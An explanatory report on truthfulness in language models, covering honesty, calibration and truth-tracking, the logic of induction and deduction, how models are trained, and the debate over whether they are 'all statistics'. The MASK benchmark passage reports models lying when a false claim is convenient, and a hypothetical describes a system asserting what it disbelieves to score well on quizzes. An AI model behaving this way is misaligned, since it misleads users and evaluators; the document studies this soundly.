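# Truthfulness in AI systems: inductive learning, deductive inference and the claim that it is all statistics

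## Truth, truthfulness and the two kinds of inference

In AI research, truthfulness is the degree to which a system avoids stating falsehoods. Most of the research concerns language models, programs that reply to text with text, because people now ask them questions they used to ask a doctor or look up in a reference book. Developers train a language model by running a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model predicts a very large body of text well. They do not enter facts one at a time or write rules for reasoning. This training is inductive learning, which moves from observed cases to unobserved ones and can go wrong even when every observed case was accurate.

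Mathematical proof works by deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Induction from examples gives no such guarantee, so one worry about a machine that learns this way is that it may state truths only as often as the patterns in its examples hold for new cases, and that its proofs may be text that only resembles proof. People who hold this view often say "it is all statistics", and their opponents reply that the phrase is either trivial or wrong. Much of the disagreement comes from conflating distinct ideas, and the word "truthful" causes the most confusion.

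### Four properties under one word

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so all three answers were wrong. Even a reader who didn't know his birthday could tell that at least two were wrong, since a person has only one birthday.

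Saying that a model was not truthful does not identify what failed. Suppose a woman's birthday is 12 October, but a model has picked up 3 July from an inaccurate web page. If it answers "3 July", its answer is false but matches what it has stored. *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) therefore distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A system is *truthful* if its statements are true, or at least rarely false, whatever it "believes". It is *honest* if its statements match what it internally represents as true. The paper calls a system "undeluded" if its beliefs are accurate, and a system that is both honest and undeluded will be truthful.

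A model can also give a true answer dishonestly. Suppose a second model has also stored 3 July, but its training rewarded agreement with an answer key that lists 12 October, so it outputs 12 October, the correct date. Evans, in a call for research proposals, gives a similar example of a system that believes the Earth is flat but asserts that it is round to do better on science quizzes. He also points out that truthfulness does not require knowledge. A model that declines every question about birthdays never states a false one, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know one.

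Researchers can measure the two properties separately. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses about 1,500 test cases, each built around a proposition known to be true or false. The researchers first gave a model a task, such as drafting a press statement, in which a false claim would be convenient. Then they asked it about the same proposition several times in neutral terms, and took a consistent answer as its belief. They counted a statement that contradicted this belief as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date. The distinction still matters, because a test of factual accuracy alone would have ranked the models by knowledge without detecting the lies.

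Ren and colleagues use a working definition of belief, which leaves aside the dispute over whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense. They record a model whose neutral answers keep changing as having no belief on the point. By that rule, DeepSeek-V3's three dates in the birthday case were neither lies nor honest reports, because the model had no settled belief to contradict or report. The honest reply would have been that it did not know.

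Developers' documents may use these terms differently. Anthropic, for example, lists "truthful" among the traits it wants its Claude models to have and explains it as sincerely asserting only what Claude believes to be true. Evans and colleagues would call that honesty. This report uses both terms as they defined them in 2021.

A system is *calibrated* when its stated or implied probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70 per cent of the dates it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. Leaving out leap years, a model with no information about the woman is perfectly calibrated if it puts a probability of 1/365 on each date. But if the prompt insists on a date and the model draws one from those probabilities, it will state a falsehood 364 times in 365. It could have stayed truthful by stating the probability instead. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a version of this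 result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, for facts that cannot be worked out from the training text. A model can also be accurate but poorly calibrated, as it would be if it gave every person's birthday correctly but with only 50 per cent confidence.

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, and Evans notes that the likelihood of the string "Next week it will rain" is not the same as the likelihood of rain next week. People may write a sentence often because it is true, because it is a popular mistake, or because it is the title of a song. So a model whose probabilities are well calibrated for wording can still be badly calibrated about the world.

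The last property is *truth-tracking*: an answer has it if it is right because of a process that would have given a different answer had the facts been different. Once in 365 draws, the model that knows nothing will answer "12 October", which is true, but nothing about the woman caused the answer. Philosophers have long refused to count lucky successes like this as knowledge; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes Bertrand Russell and Keith Lehrer, among others, saying so. Robert Nozick built a theory of knowledge on this point. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Philosophical Explanations*, he held that a person knows something only if their belief tracks the truth across similar situations, so that they would believe it where it is true and not where it is false. We can apply the same test to a machine without taking a position on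 whether it has beliefs. For the birthday question, the test is whether the model would have answered "13 October" if that had been the woman's birthday.

A model that consults the civil register passes the tracking test, even if it adds "fifty-fifty" to every date it copies out. An answer can therefore track the truth even when its stated confidence is badly calibrated. A model that absorbed the right date from a biography during training is a mixed case. If the birthday had been different, the biography would have given a different date, and the model's answer would probably have changed too. But if the biography had contained a misprint that its publisher corrected last week, the correction could not have reached a model whose training had already ended. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) is largely about that gap between inherited and live correction. Reynolds uses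 "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick, to mean any patterned support for getting things right.

Truthfulness and calibration describe a system's record over many answers, while tracking concerns what caused a particular answer. A single correct date is therefore weak evidence of any of the three, because a guesser also gets one right now and then.

### Why no theory of truth is needed first

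Philosophers disagree about what truth is, and this section does not need to settle the question. On the correspondence theory, whose first vague versions come from Plato and Aristotle, a proposition is true if and only if it corresponds to a fact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* gives the main objections, which are that nobody has explained the correspondence satisfactorily and that facts are hard to count, or to describe except as whatever true propositions correspond to. Deflationists think it is a mistake to look for an explanation of what truth is. They hold that calling "snow is white" true says no more than that snow is white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) uses the examples that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela and that the earth revolves around the sun. Political history explains why the first is true and physics explains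 why the second is, but on this view there is no shared nature of truth that explains both.

Both sides nonetheless accept the same schema: "her birthday is 12 October" is true if and only if her birthday is 12 October. This is all a person needs to mark the model's answer, and all that Evans and colleagues require. Deflationists can also make the general claims that talk of truthfulness requires. They hold that the main use of the word "true" is to allow sentences such as "Everything Smith says is true", where the speaker could not list everything Smith says. "Nearly everything this model states about birthdays is true" is a sentence of the same type. Deflationists do give up truth as an explanation of success, but this matters little here, because on either view an account of why a model gets dates right will involve registers, web pages and training.

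### Deduction, induction and abduction

An inference is deductive when the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion. OpenStax's *Types of Inferences*, a chapter in an introductory textbook, gives this example: either a trip to the movies tonight or a party tomorrow is possible; the trip is not possible; therefore, the party is. The guarantee comes from the form "X or Y; not X; therefore Y", which works for any statements X and Y. The form does not guarantee that the premises are true. If the host has cancelled the party, the argument is still valid, but one of its premises is false.

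An invalid deduction can be worded much like a valid one: "If it snows more than three inches, the schools close. The schools closed. Therefore, it snowed more than three inches." The conclusion doesn't follow, because a power cut would also have closed the schools. A reader or machine that judged the argument by its wording would accept it, and so would be imitating deduction rather than carrying it out.

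Induction goes from observed cases to unobserved ones. Someone who has seen the red-winged blackbirds return in the second week of March every year concludes that they will do so next year. The conclusion goes beyond the evidence, so it is at best probable. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that this is true even of the conclusion that the sun will rise tomorrow. Abduction goes from evidence to the hypothesis that would best explain it. In the textbook's example, a loaf of pumpkin bread has vanished from the counter, crumbs and a shredded bag are on the floor, and the dog will not meet its owner's eye. The owner concludes that the dog ate the bread, but could be wrong.

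These kinds of inference depend on one another in practice. As OpenStax notes, people often know the premises of their deductions only by induction. Someone who sees a model answer hard questions well and concludes that it must be working the answers out is reasoning by abduction. The strength of that abduction depends on what else could explain the answers.

### Learning by each kind

Inductive learning fits a rule to examples. For instance, a programmer supplies ten thousand labelled photographs, the learning procedure finds a rule that fits them, and the rule is then used to label new photographs. Any finite set of examples is consistent with many rules. The sequence 2, 4, 6 fits both "add two each time" and "any increasing numbers". The choice between rules therefore depends on more than the data. It also depends on what researchers call the learner's inductive bias, the assumptions that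 make it prefer one generalisation over others that fit equally well.

Deductive learning makes explicit what given premises already entail. A theorem prover derives consequences from axioms. An expert system, which many companies adopted in the 1980s, applies if–then rules that engineers have collected from specialists. In the same decade, researchers worked on programs that could learn from an example by proving something about it. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) illustrate this method in *Explanation-Based Generalization* with the problem of deciding when it is safe to stack one object on another.

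Their program begins with a definition (stacking x on y is safe if y is not fragile, or if x is lighter than y) and some background rules, including that weight is volume times density and that an end table weighs 5 unless the program has other information. It then receives one example, a red box of volume 1 and density 0.1 sitting on a blue end table. It proves from its rules that this stack is safe, because the box weighs 0.1 and the table weighs 5. It then goes back through the proof and works out how far each value could change without breaking a step. This gives the general rule that it is safe to put anything on an end table if its volume times its density is less than 5. The rule doesn't mention colour because the proof never used it. An inductive learner would have needed many examples to learn that colour doesn't matter, or a built-in bias towards ignoring it.

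But the program had to have the relevant theory beforehand, and its new rule followed from what it already held. The rule was quicker to use because it took one multiplication and one comparison instead of a search for a proof. People can gain more than speed from deduction, since nobody sees all the consequences of what they accept. A theorem may follow from familiar axioms for centuries before someone proves it. But deduction never adds content beyond its premises, and any errors in them can carry over to the conclusions. If a particular end table weighs 2, the stacking rule will allow some loads heavier than the table.

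Only induction can add information that was not already implicit in what the learner had, and it always risks error. *A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning* (Flann and Dietterich, 1989) found that many supposedly deductive learning programs relied on unacknowledged induction. One of them, LEX2, learned to solve integrals. After solving the integral of 5x², it proved that a certain step works for any integrand of the form c·xʳ, except where r is −1. It then adopted the rule that this step is the *best* one to take in all such cases, which the proof had not shown. Given 0·x⁴, the program followed its rule when it should have multiplied out the zero. The rule combined a proved claim, that the step works, with an unproved one, that the step is best, and did not mark which was which.

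### How a language model is made

Language models learn inductively at every stage of training, starting with next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) gives the penalty as 0.01 when the right token had a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 when it had a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The procedure shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, then repeats with more text. An enormous number of these shifts produces a base model, which writes by drawing a token from its own probabilities, appending it to the text,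 and repeating.

That recipe never mentions truth. Lopez-Paz argues that probability under the training text is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth: unlikely things happen every day, and a lie that people repeat a million times becomes a very probable sentence. This is right about the training objective, but it leaves open what a model has to learn to meet that objective. Facts about the world are some of the most useful things to learn for predicting text about the world. It also matters little that the output comes one token at a time, since, as Kalai and colleagues remark, human speakers produce one word at a time too.

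A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In preference training, people (or other models standing in for them) compare answers, and the procedure makes the preferred kind more probable. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. However, it can only reward what the raters like, and a rater who does not know the woman's birthday cannot tell whether 12 October or 3 July is correct.

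Training on checkable tasks avoids that weakness where such tasks are available. Developers choose problems with an automatic test, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that has to run correctly. The model makes many attempts, and training shifts its parameters towards the attempts that passed. The training signal then reflects something close to truth, at least for the final answer. But a test that checks only the final answer gives a flawed derivation the same reward as a sound one if both reach the right result.

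When in use, models now commonly write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, so the model can use partial results in later steps. Many systems also give the model tools, such as a search engine or a database, which can supply a birthday that was never in the training text. Reynolds gives the example of a model that writes a function, runs it, reads the error message and revises the code. A model that writes the function in one go may also get it right, but if it makes a mistake, it has no error message to help it fix the code.

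Training is entirely inductive, but what the trained system does may not be. A child learns long multiplication inductively, from a teacher's worked examples, and can then multiply numbers that were not in any of them.

### Three routes to 408

A model asked for 17 × 24 will very likely output 408, which is correct. It could produce this answer by recall. Multiplication tables and school exercises are common on the web, so "17 × 24 = 408" may have appeared in the training text often enough for the model to reproduce it, much as it reproduces a famous person's birthday.

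It could also have generalised from similar sums. A number ending in 7 times a number ending in 4 always gives a number ending in 8. The product should be around 20 × 20 = 400, and it must lie between 16 × 24 = 384 and 17 × 25 = 425. Only 388, 398, 408 and 418 are left, and 408 is the closest to a rough estimate of 410. This method gets the answer without multiplying 17 by 24, by combining a pattern in last digits with an estimate, both of which a learner can pick up from examples.

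The model could instead have derived that 17 × 24 is 408 by splitting 24 into 20 + 4, multiplying each part by 17 to get 340 and 68, and adding the results. Given the rules of arithmetic, each step guarantees the next.

A model can answer 408 to 17 × 24 by deriving it, recalling it, or making an estimate and correcting it with a last-digit pattern. The output is the same in each case, so inferring a derivation from the digits is an abductive inference with two plausible rivals. Written steps are limited evidence, because a model could recall 408 and then produce a tidy derivation that ends there. Nozick's question does not help directly either, because 17 × 24 is 408 in every possible situation, and a process that always printed "408" would never be wrong about it. For arithmetic, the test has to vary the question instead of the facts. Recall fails on a pair of numbers that appeared nowhere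 in the training text, and an estimate corrected by a last-digit pattern will get the middle digits wrong once the numbers are long. A derivation keeps working as long as the model carries out each step correctly.

Lopez-Paz describes the same problem in a smaller setting, where a model learns to add pairs of three-digit binary numbers without error. Counting numbers with leading zeros, there are only 64 such pairs, so the model could memorise the answers as a table, but it would then be unable to add four-digit numbers. It could instead learn the rule for carrying, which works at any length. He adds a third possibility, that a model might follow the correct procedure on three-digit numbers and still diverge unpredictably on longer ones, because nothing in its training objective constrained what it would do there.

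## What "it is all statistics" can mean, and the arguments for and against

A model trained to add binary numbers might memorise the sums or learn to carry. In both cases training fitted its parameters to examples, so "it is all statistics" is a fair description of how it learned. But people who use the phrase often also mean that the model only looks up which things tend to occur together, which is true if it memorised the sums but not if it learned to carry.

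"It is all statistics" can refer to at least four claims. The *training claim* is that data determine the model's parameters. The *expression claim* is that statistics can express exact rules, because an exact rule is a probability model that uses only the probabilities 0 and 1. The *computation claim* is that the trained model only looks up how often words occur together. The *justification claim* is that a track record is the only reason anyone could have to believe one of the model's answers. Critics usually want to establish the computation claim or the justification claim, but often the only evidence they give is the training claim.

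### Fitted parameters and exact rules

Norvig's *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* defines a statistical model as a mathematical model that is adjusted or trained on data. If "it is all statistics" refers to training in this sense, it is true of every language model, and nobody disputes it. It is still a factual claim, since it would be false of a 1980s expert system whose rules engineers wrote by hand.

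Norvig's definition also covers Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², which gives the force between masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r. Physicists estimate the constant G from experimental data that contain random error. The formula then gives one exact force for any two masses, including pairs that nobody has measured. Newton's law has a parameter fitted to data but doesn't work by looking up frequencies, so the training claim does not entail the computation claim.

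A critic could answer that Newton supplied the form of the equation and left only one number to estimate from data. In a language model, training sets billions of numbers from data, and nobody wrote down the equations for grammar or arithmetic beforehand. This difference makes it much harder to find out what the trained model computes, but it is no reason to assume that the model is doing a lookup.

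In another of Norvig's examples, every US Supreme Court justice shakes hands with every other when the Court convenes. One can calculate the number of handshakes among n justices with the formula n(n − 1)/2, or look it up in a table of the answers for 0 to 9 justices: 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 36. The table and the formula agree on every case that can arise with nine seats. If Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would still give the answer, 45, but the table would have no entry for it.

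In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the name "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it can do. They argue that this inference leaves out later training, which rewards other things, and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

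The expression claim is mathematical. For any exact rule f, such as multiplication, a probability model that gives probability 1 to the output f(x) and 0 to everything else behaves identically to the rule. Norvig concludes that the only valid criticism of probabilistic models in general could be that they are too expressive.

The claim that probability models can express exact rules needs two qualifications for real language models. First, these models turn an internal score s for each token into a probability with the softmax formula, which *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024) sets out: the probability of token a is exp(sₐ) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all tokens. Since exp(s) is always positive, a wrong token can have a tiny probability but never exactly zero, though a system that always outputs the most probable token can still follow an exact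 rule. Second, the claim holds for probability models as a class, but a particular design may have no parameter settings that express a given rule. Millière and Buckner note that complexity theory puts provable bounds on what transformers, the usual design for language models, can compute without changes to the design or to how people run it. A proof of that kind would refute the claim for one design and one rule. Even where suitable settings exist, training may not find them.

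### Mill and Frege on whether logic is induction too

Some philosophers have held that all knowledge, including logic and mathematics, is inductive. If they are right, the justification claim is as true of people as it is of machines. John Stuart Mill held in his *System of Logic* (1843) that "all knowledge consists in generalization from experience". He thought people know that all men are mortal only because they have observed individual deaths. He thought the same about arithmetic. In his view, 2 + 1 = 3 is a fact about collections, which people learn by seeing three pebbles separate into a pair and a single pebble and come together again. EBSCO's summary of Frege's *The Foundations of Arithmetic* describes Mill as treating the truths of arithmetic as high-level inductive generalisations.

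Gottlob Frege, the German logician, replied in that book that if everything in the world were nailed down, nobody could separate the pebbles, and on Mill's view 2 + 1 would not be 3. He also asked what physical facts lie beneath the numbers 0 and 1. The first objection is a little unfair, since Mill could reply that the pebbles could still be separated if someone pulled the nails out. But it points to a serious difficulty, which is that generalisations from experience are supposed to be open to counterexamples, and people don't treat arithmetic that way. If two drops of water run together into one, people say that the drops merged, and nobody counts this as evidence against 1 + 1 = 2. Mill's defenders can answer that arithmetic has succeeded so often that it is always more sensible to conclude that the drops merged than that arithmetic is wrong.

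Mill had more trouble explaining logic. He distinguished real inferences, which reach something new, from verbal ones, which only restate their premises, and he held that all real inferences rest on experience. Skorupski (2005), in *Language and logic*, asks whether "Everything is F, so a is F" is real or verbal. If it were real, it would need support from experience, but people already rely on it whenever they apply a general truth, so Mill can't call it real. To call it verbal, he has to read "Everything is F" as a long list: a is F, and b is F, and so on. But such a list leaves out the fact that there are no other cases. The remaining option is to say that "Everything is F" expresses a commitment to infer rather than a statement. Skorupski finds both ideas nearly explicit in Mill, but neither worked out. Skorupski (2005), in *Inductive science*, suggests that a later empiricism could do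 better if it accepted the hypothetical method, in which people accept a hypothesis because its consequences fit what they observe. People could then believe arithmetic because the sciences that use it succeed, rather than because of what they observe when they count objects such as pebbles.

The justification claim does not depend on who wins this argument. Suppose a stranger who has been wrong 99 times in a row says that 8,051 is 83 × 97. Anyone can check this by doing the multiplication, and the stranger's record then makes no difference. A Millian will say that trust in multiplication itself rests on long experience, and perhaps it does, but that experience is separate from the stranger's record.

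So the justification claim is false for answers that come with something we can check, such as a number's factors or a formal proof. It is much closer to true for a birthday that a model recites from memory. Someone could defend the claim by counting all trust in methods as trust in a track record, but it would then apply equally to a mathematician's published proof.

### Chomsky's objections and Norvig's reply

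The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1950s that statistical models miss what matters about language. One argument in *Syntactic Structures* (1957) concerns sentences such as "She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles around in any way with electrical equipment". The verb must agree with the subject ("she fiddles", "I fiddle") no matter how many times the speaker repeats "ever".

The statistical models of the day were Markov chains, which predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. Suppose the chain uses the last five words. After five repetitions of "ever", those words are the same whether the sentence began with "I" or "she", so the chain must give "fiddles" the same probability in both cases and be wrong in at least one. A chain with a longer memory fails in the same way when "ever" is repeated enough times.

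Norvig accepts that this proof holds for Markov chains but denies that it applies to other statistical models. A model can store one extra piece of information, whether the subject takes "fiddle" or "fiddles", keep it through any number of "evers", and still assign probabilities to words. Other sentences require richer models, and linguists have built probabilistic grammars that work over whole sentence trees.

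Chomsky's better-known example compares "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless, with its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", which is not grammatical. He argued that English speakers had never encountered either sentence, so a model built on past frequencies could not tell them apart. But a model can estimate the probability of a new sentence from the kinds of words in it. Norvig reports that Fernando Pereira trained a simple model of this sort on newspaper text, and it gave the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability of its reversal. Because Chomsky's sentence might have appeared in the newspapers, Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model trained on books printed between 1800 and 1954, and the grammatical sentence was still about 10,000 times more probable.

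The number of probabilities a Markov chain needs is also evidence against a literal version of the computation claim. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a chain that looks at the previous two words needs 10¹⁵ probabilities, by Norvig's count. Looking at the previous five would take 10³⁰, far more than the number of parameters in any language model. A model that stays on topic over several pages therefore can't be storing a frequency for every possible context, and has to compress what it learned. This rules out a simple table of frequencies, but it doesn't prove that the model reasons, because the compressed form may be a set of crude shortcuts.

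Chomsky's other complaint was about explanation. At a symposium in 2011 he said that statistical work on language "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". *Straw men and Bee Science* (Liberman, 2011) transcribes a lecture from the year before, in which Chomsky said that nobody would look for the laws of motion by filming falling leaves and running a massive statistical analysis, or study how bees communicate by filming swarms. Liberman answers with the history of bee research. A scientist had concluded from laboratory studies that bees were colour-blind, but Karl von Frisch doubted it because he knew from fieldwork how bees respond to bright flowers. Von Frisch later won a Nobel Prize for work that relied heavily on detailed observation.

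Liberman and Norvig have the stronger argument about method, but Chomsky's complaint points to a real risk for truthfulness. Someone who has only the handshake table can predict perfectly for up to nine justices without knowing why the numbers are what they are. Similarly, a model's accurate predictions on familiar cases don't show whether it has learned anything that will work on unfamiliar ones.

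### The case for symbols

Millière and Buckner describe a dilemma for neural networks that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn developed from this worry in 1988. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". A symbolic system has this ability automatically, because it stores "Jerry", "Paul" and "loves" as separate parts and applies the same rule to them in either order. A neural network has no such parts built in, so Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks will either fail to show this regularity or show it by implementing a symbolic system.

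This dilemma, often counted as an argument for "it is all statistics", supports the computation claim only if networks fail. A network that succeeds by implementing symbolic rules would be a counterexample to the computation claim. Millière and Buckner note that researchers also disagree about whether a network, to succeed, has to match a symbolic system, which is guaranteed to handle both orders, or people, who are only mostly reliable.

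Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, makes a more specific and testable case. He grants that language models have rich internal representations but thinks these are the wrong kind because they lack variables. The rule x + 0 = x holds for any x, including numbers the learner has never seen. A learner without variables would have to pick up the pattern from many particular sums, and could go wrong on an unusual one. Marcus predicts that such systems will be brittle on inputs unlike their training data unless developers add symbolic machinery. Experiments that control exactly what a model is trained on can test this prediction. The prediction matters less in practice now that developers let models call calculators and proof checkers, because the combined system contains explicit rules.

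### Watching and intervening

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, raises a different objection. He argues that observational data alone are not enough to determine what would happen if somebody intervened.

Suppose a survey of 100 people finds 40 who take a vitamin and are healthy, 10 who take it and are ill, 10 who don't take it and are healthy, and 40 who don't take it and are ill. Of those who take it, 80 per cent are healthy, against 20 per cent of the rest. If the vitamin causes the difference, giving it to everyone would make 80 per cent of them healthy. If instead healthy people are just more likely to buy vitamins, giving it to everyone would change nothing, and 50 per cent would be healthy, as before. The survey would look the same in both cases, so asking a million more people would make the percentages more precise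 but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about language models in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*. They write that people infer fire from smoke because they know that fire causes smoke, whereas a model outputs "fire" after "smoke" because the two words often occur together.

One reply is that text records interventions as well as passive observations. It includes reports of trials in which researchers decided at random who got a vitamin, repair manuals, and programmers' accounts of which change fixed a bug. A model that learns from these has evidence about interventions, though the evidence is second-hand and includes the errors in the original texts. Another reply is that a model with tools can intervene itself, for example by changing a program and running it again.

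These replies seem right, but they don't help with a question when nobody has run the relevant experiment and the model can't run it either. A human reading the same surveys would be equally unable to answer it. Pearl's argument is about the limits of what any learner can conclude from a given kind of data, so it doesn't support the computation claim, which is about what a model does with the data it has.

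### The denial that machines use induction

The philosopher Karl Popper denied that science relies on induction. On his account, scientists make bold guesses, deduce what should follow from them, and drop the guesses that fail. *Machine Learning from Examples* (Datteri, Hosni and Tamburrini, 2005) extends this account to machines. One of its cases is ID3, a program that learns to classify things by building a tree of questions from labelled examples. It puts the questions that best separate the examples near the top and stops as soon as the tree fits, so it favours short trees. If this inductive bias is written as a set of assumptions B, and the training examples are called D, then the program's classification of a new case x follows logically from B, D and x, and ID3 can be described as a theorem prover that uses guesses as some of its premises.

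They make the same point with a robot that has to find its way past obstacles. Under one learning strategy, the robot keeps further away from obstacles when it stops making progress, which gets it around a dense cluster. Among evenly spaced obstacles, the same strategy would keep it out of every gap, and a strategy that makes it keep less distance works. The designers' choice of strategy therefore depends on an assumption about the kind of place the robot will meet.

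This redescription is valid, but it works for any computer program, because a program's output follows logically from a full description of the program and its input. That includes a language model once someone fixes its random numbers. The redescription moves the risk of error from the inference to the premises, where B now has to include an assumption such as "short trees that fit these examples will also fit new ones". Whether we call the result "induction" or "deduction from a guess" is a matter of definition and doesn't change any prediction about how often the program will be right.

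Their point about track records is stronger. ID3 can fit its examples perfectly and still do badly on new cases, because the pattern it found was a coincidence. Defending the program on the ground that it has usually done well before means generalising from past cases to future ones, which is the step that needed defending. A track record is therefore a good ground for belief only if the new cases resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. Learning theory can state conditions under which this holds, but a track record cannot show that those conditions will continue to hold.

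### Stochastic parrots

The best-known version of "it is all statistics" comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They say a language model haphazardly stitches together sequences of words from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". They argue that languages pair forms with meanings, and that a model has no access to meaning because its training data contain only forms. They add that models which passed tests of language understanding did worse once researchers removed accidental cues that gave away the answers. Much of the paper is about harm rather than cognition. They warn that readers assume someone is accountable for the truth of a fluent text, when with a language model there may be nobody.

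Bender had already defended the argument about form in a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller, using a thought experiment that Gomes and Shyam retell. Two people stranded on separate islands talk through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies, but it has never seen anything on land. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus will never grasp what the words mean, however good its predictions become. Gomes and Shyam object that people get most of their knowledge from what others have written, without contact with the things described, and that centuries of observation and experiment have tied written language closely to the world. They say this removes an argument against models but does not establish that any model understands anything.

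Bender and Koller wrongly predicted that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". They deserve some credit for making a testable claim, because later uses of "stochastic parrot" are often harder to test.

By 2026 the phrase had come to cover at least seven claims:

- A language model is a Markov chain.
- It lacks the internal operations that reasoning requires.
- Its skill is a surface effect of training and will collapse on unfamiliar problems.
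- It can't really change its mind, because its parameters stay fixed after training.
- Nobody can hold it to account for what it asserts.
- It has no goals of its own.
- It lacks consciousness, or a soul.

The claim about Markov chains is false. Experiments can test the claim that skill will collapse on unfamiliar problems, and they can test the claim about missing operations if its defenders name the operations. Most developers keep a model's parameters fixed while it is in use, but the model can still use new information in its prompt. Accountability depends on what companies and courts decide, so more capable models can't settle it. It still affects trust, because one reason to believe a doctor is that the doctor answers for mistakes. Consciousness has nothing to do with parroting or chance.

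Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, restated the case in 2026. She distinguishes language models from the larger AI systems that developers build around them, and says that the systems are not stochastic parrots. She still applies the term to the models, meaning that they repeat short spans of text that are probable continuations, not whole documents. She also values the phrase as a warning, because people tend to assume that fluent language comes from a human-like mechanism.

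The warning is sound, because fluent output doesn't establish that a model has a human-like mechanism. But the way a model was trained doesn't establish that its mechanism is parrot-like either. For example, 408 can be a probable continuation of "17 × 24 =" whether or not the model multiplied to get it.

Others think the term is out of date. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) points out that the term described models trained only to predict the next token, which behave very differently from the systems people use now. That is true, and it rules out some careless uses of the phrase. But the additional training doesn't by itself show that the newer systems compute in a different way.

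Floridi and colleagues give the fullest recent defence of the computation claim. They argue that a model asked who first walked on the Moon outputs "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most common completion in its training data, and that a model asked why a car won't start on a cold morning lists a weak battery and thick oil because it has learned from many such explanations. They grant that models can recombine what they have learned in new ways, but call this statistical inference. They compare a model that beats people at a reasoning test to a student who has seen many worked examples and fails when the format changes.

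Much of this reasoning infers what models compute from how they learn. Newton's law is a counterexample to that inference, since it was learned from observations but is used to make deductions. The point about changed formats is better evidence because a model can pass or fail such a test, but the results go out of date quickly. Models now solve research problems in mathematics that had no worked solution to imitate, and a student who could do that after studying examples would have learned some mathematics.

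Researchers can test the computation claim by giving a model problems where familiar wording suggests the wrong answer, or by altering its internal states and seeing what changes. Millière and Buckner cite a study in which erasing a model's information about singular and plural damaged its ability to match verbs to subjects. That result is hard to explain if the model only uses data on which words occur together. A critic could still say that the model uses some statistical pattern, but if even carrying the one in a sum counts as a statistical pattern, the claim is true by definition and no result could refute it.

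### Whether people are statistics too

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered the 2021 paper with the tweet "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", which Tyson quotes in *LLM? More Like "Limited" Language Model*. Gilestro argues the point at length in *The Mimicry Trap*. He writes that critics discount a model's success because similar material was in its training data, yet nobody discounts a human expert's knowledge because it came from books. He compares this with the reception of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in eighteenth-century Boston. Eighteen prominent citizens examined her and confirmed that she had written her own poems, but Thomas Jefferson still dismissed the poems. Gilestro says the moral situations are not comparable, but he thinks both involve a standard that no performance could meet.

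If "statistics" means that the learner was shaped by experience, it also applies to people, at least in large part. A child learns words from the speech around it, and Gomes and Shyam cite research suggesting that people predict upcoming words as they listen. Anyone who concludes that a model can't reason because it was shaped by experience would have to conclude the same about the child.

The reply shows no more than that, because two learners can both learn from examples and end up with different abilities, as the two binary adders did. Models also learn from far more words than any child hears, and most of them begin without a body or senses, so the success of either is weak evidence about the other. For the same reason, models don't refute Chomsky's view that children are born with knowledge of grammar. They show that a learner can pick up a great deal of grammar from a vast amount of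 text, but not that a child could do so from the much smaller amount of language children hear.

In lecture slides, Bender (2026) objects on moral grounds to a writer who likened language models to Deafblind people in order to argue that concepts don't require any particular sense. She says that this dehumanises Deafblind people by comparing them to something that is plainly not human. Her objection is a good reason to be careful with the analogy, but it isn't evidence about what a model computes. The argument from training can be answered using Newton's law instead of the analogy.

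## What theory can guarantee about learning from examples

Anyone who trusts a learning program such as ID3 because of its record has to assume that new cases will resemble old ones. David Hume asked in 1739 what could justify this assumption, and any account of what learning can guarantee still has to deal with his question.

### Hume's argument and Goodman's "grue"

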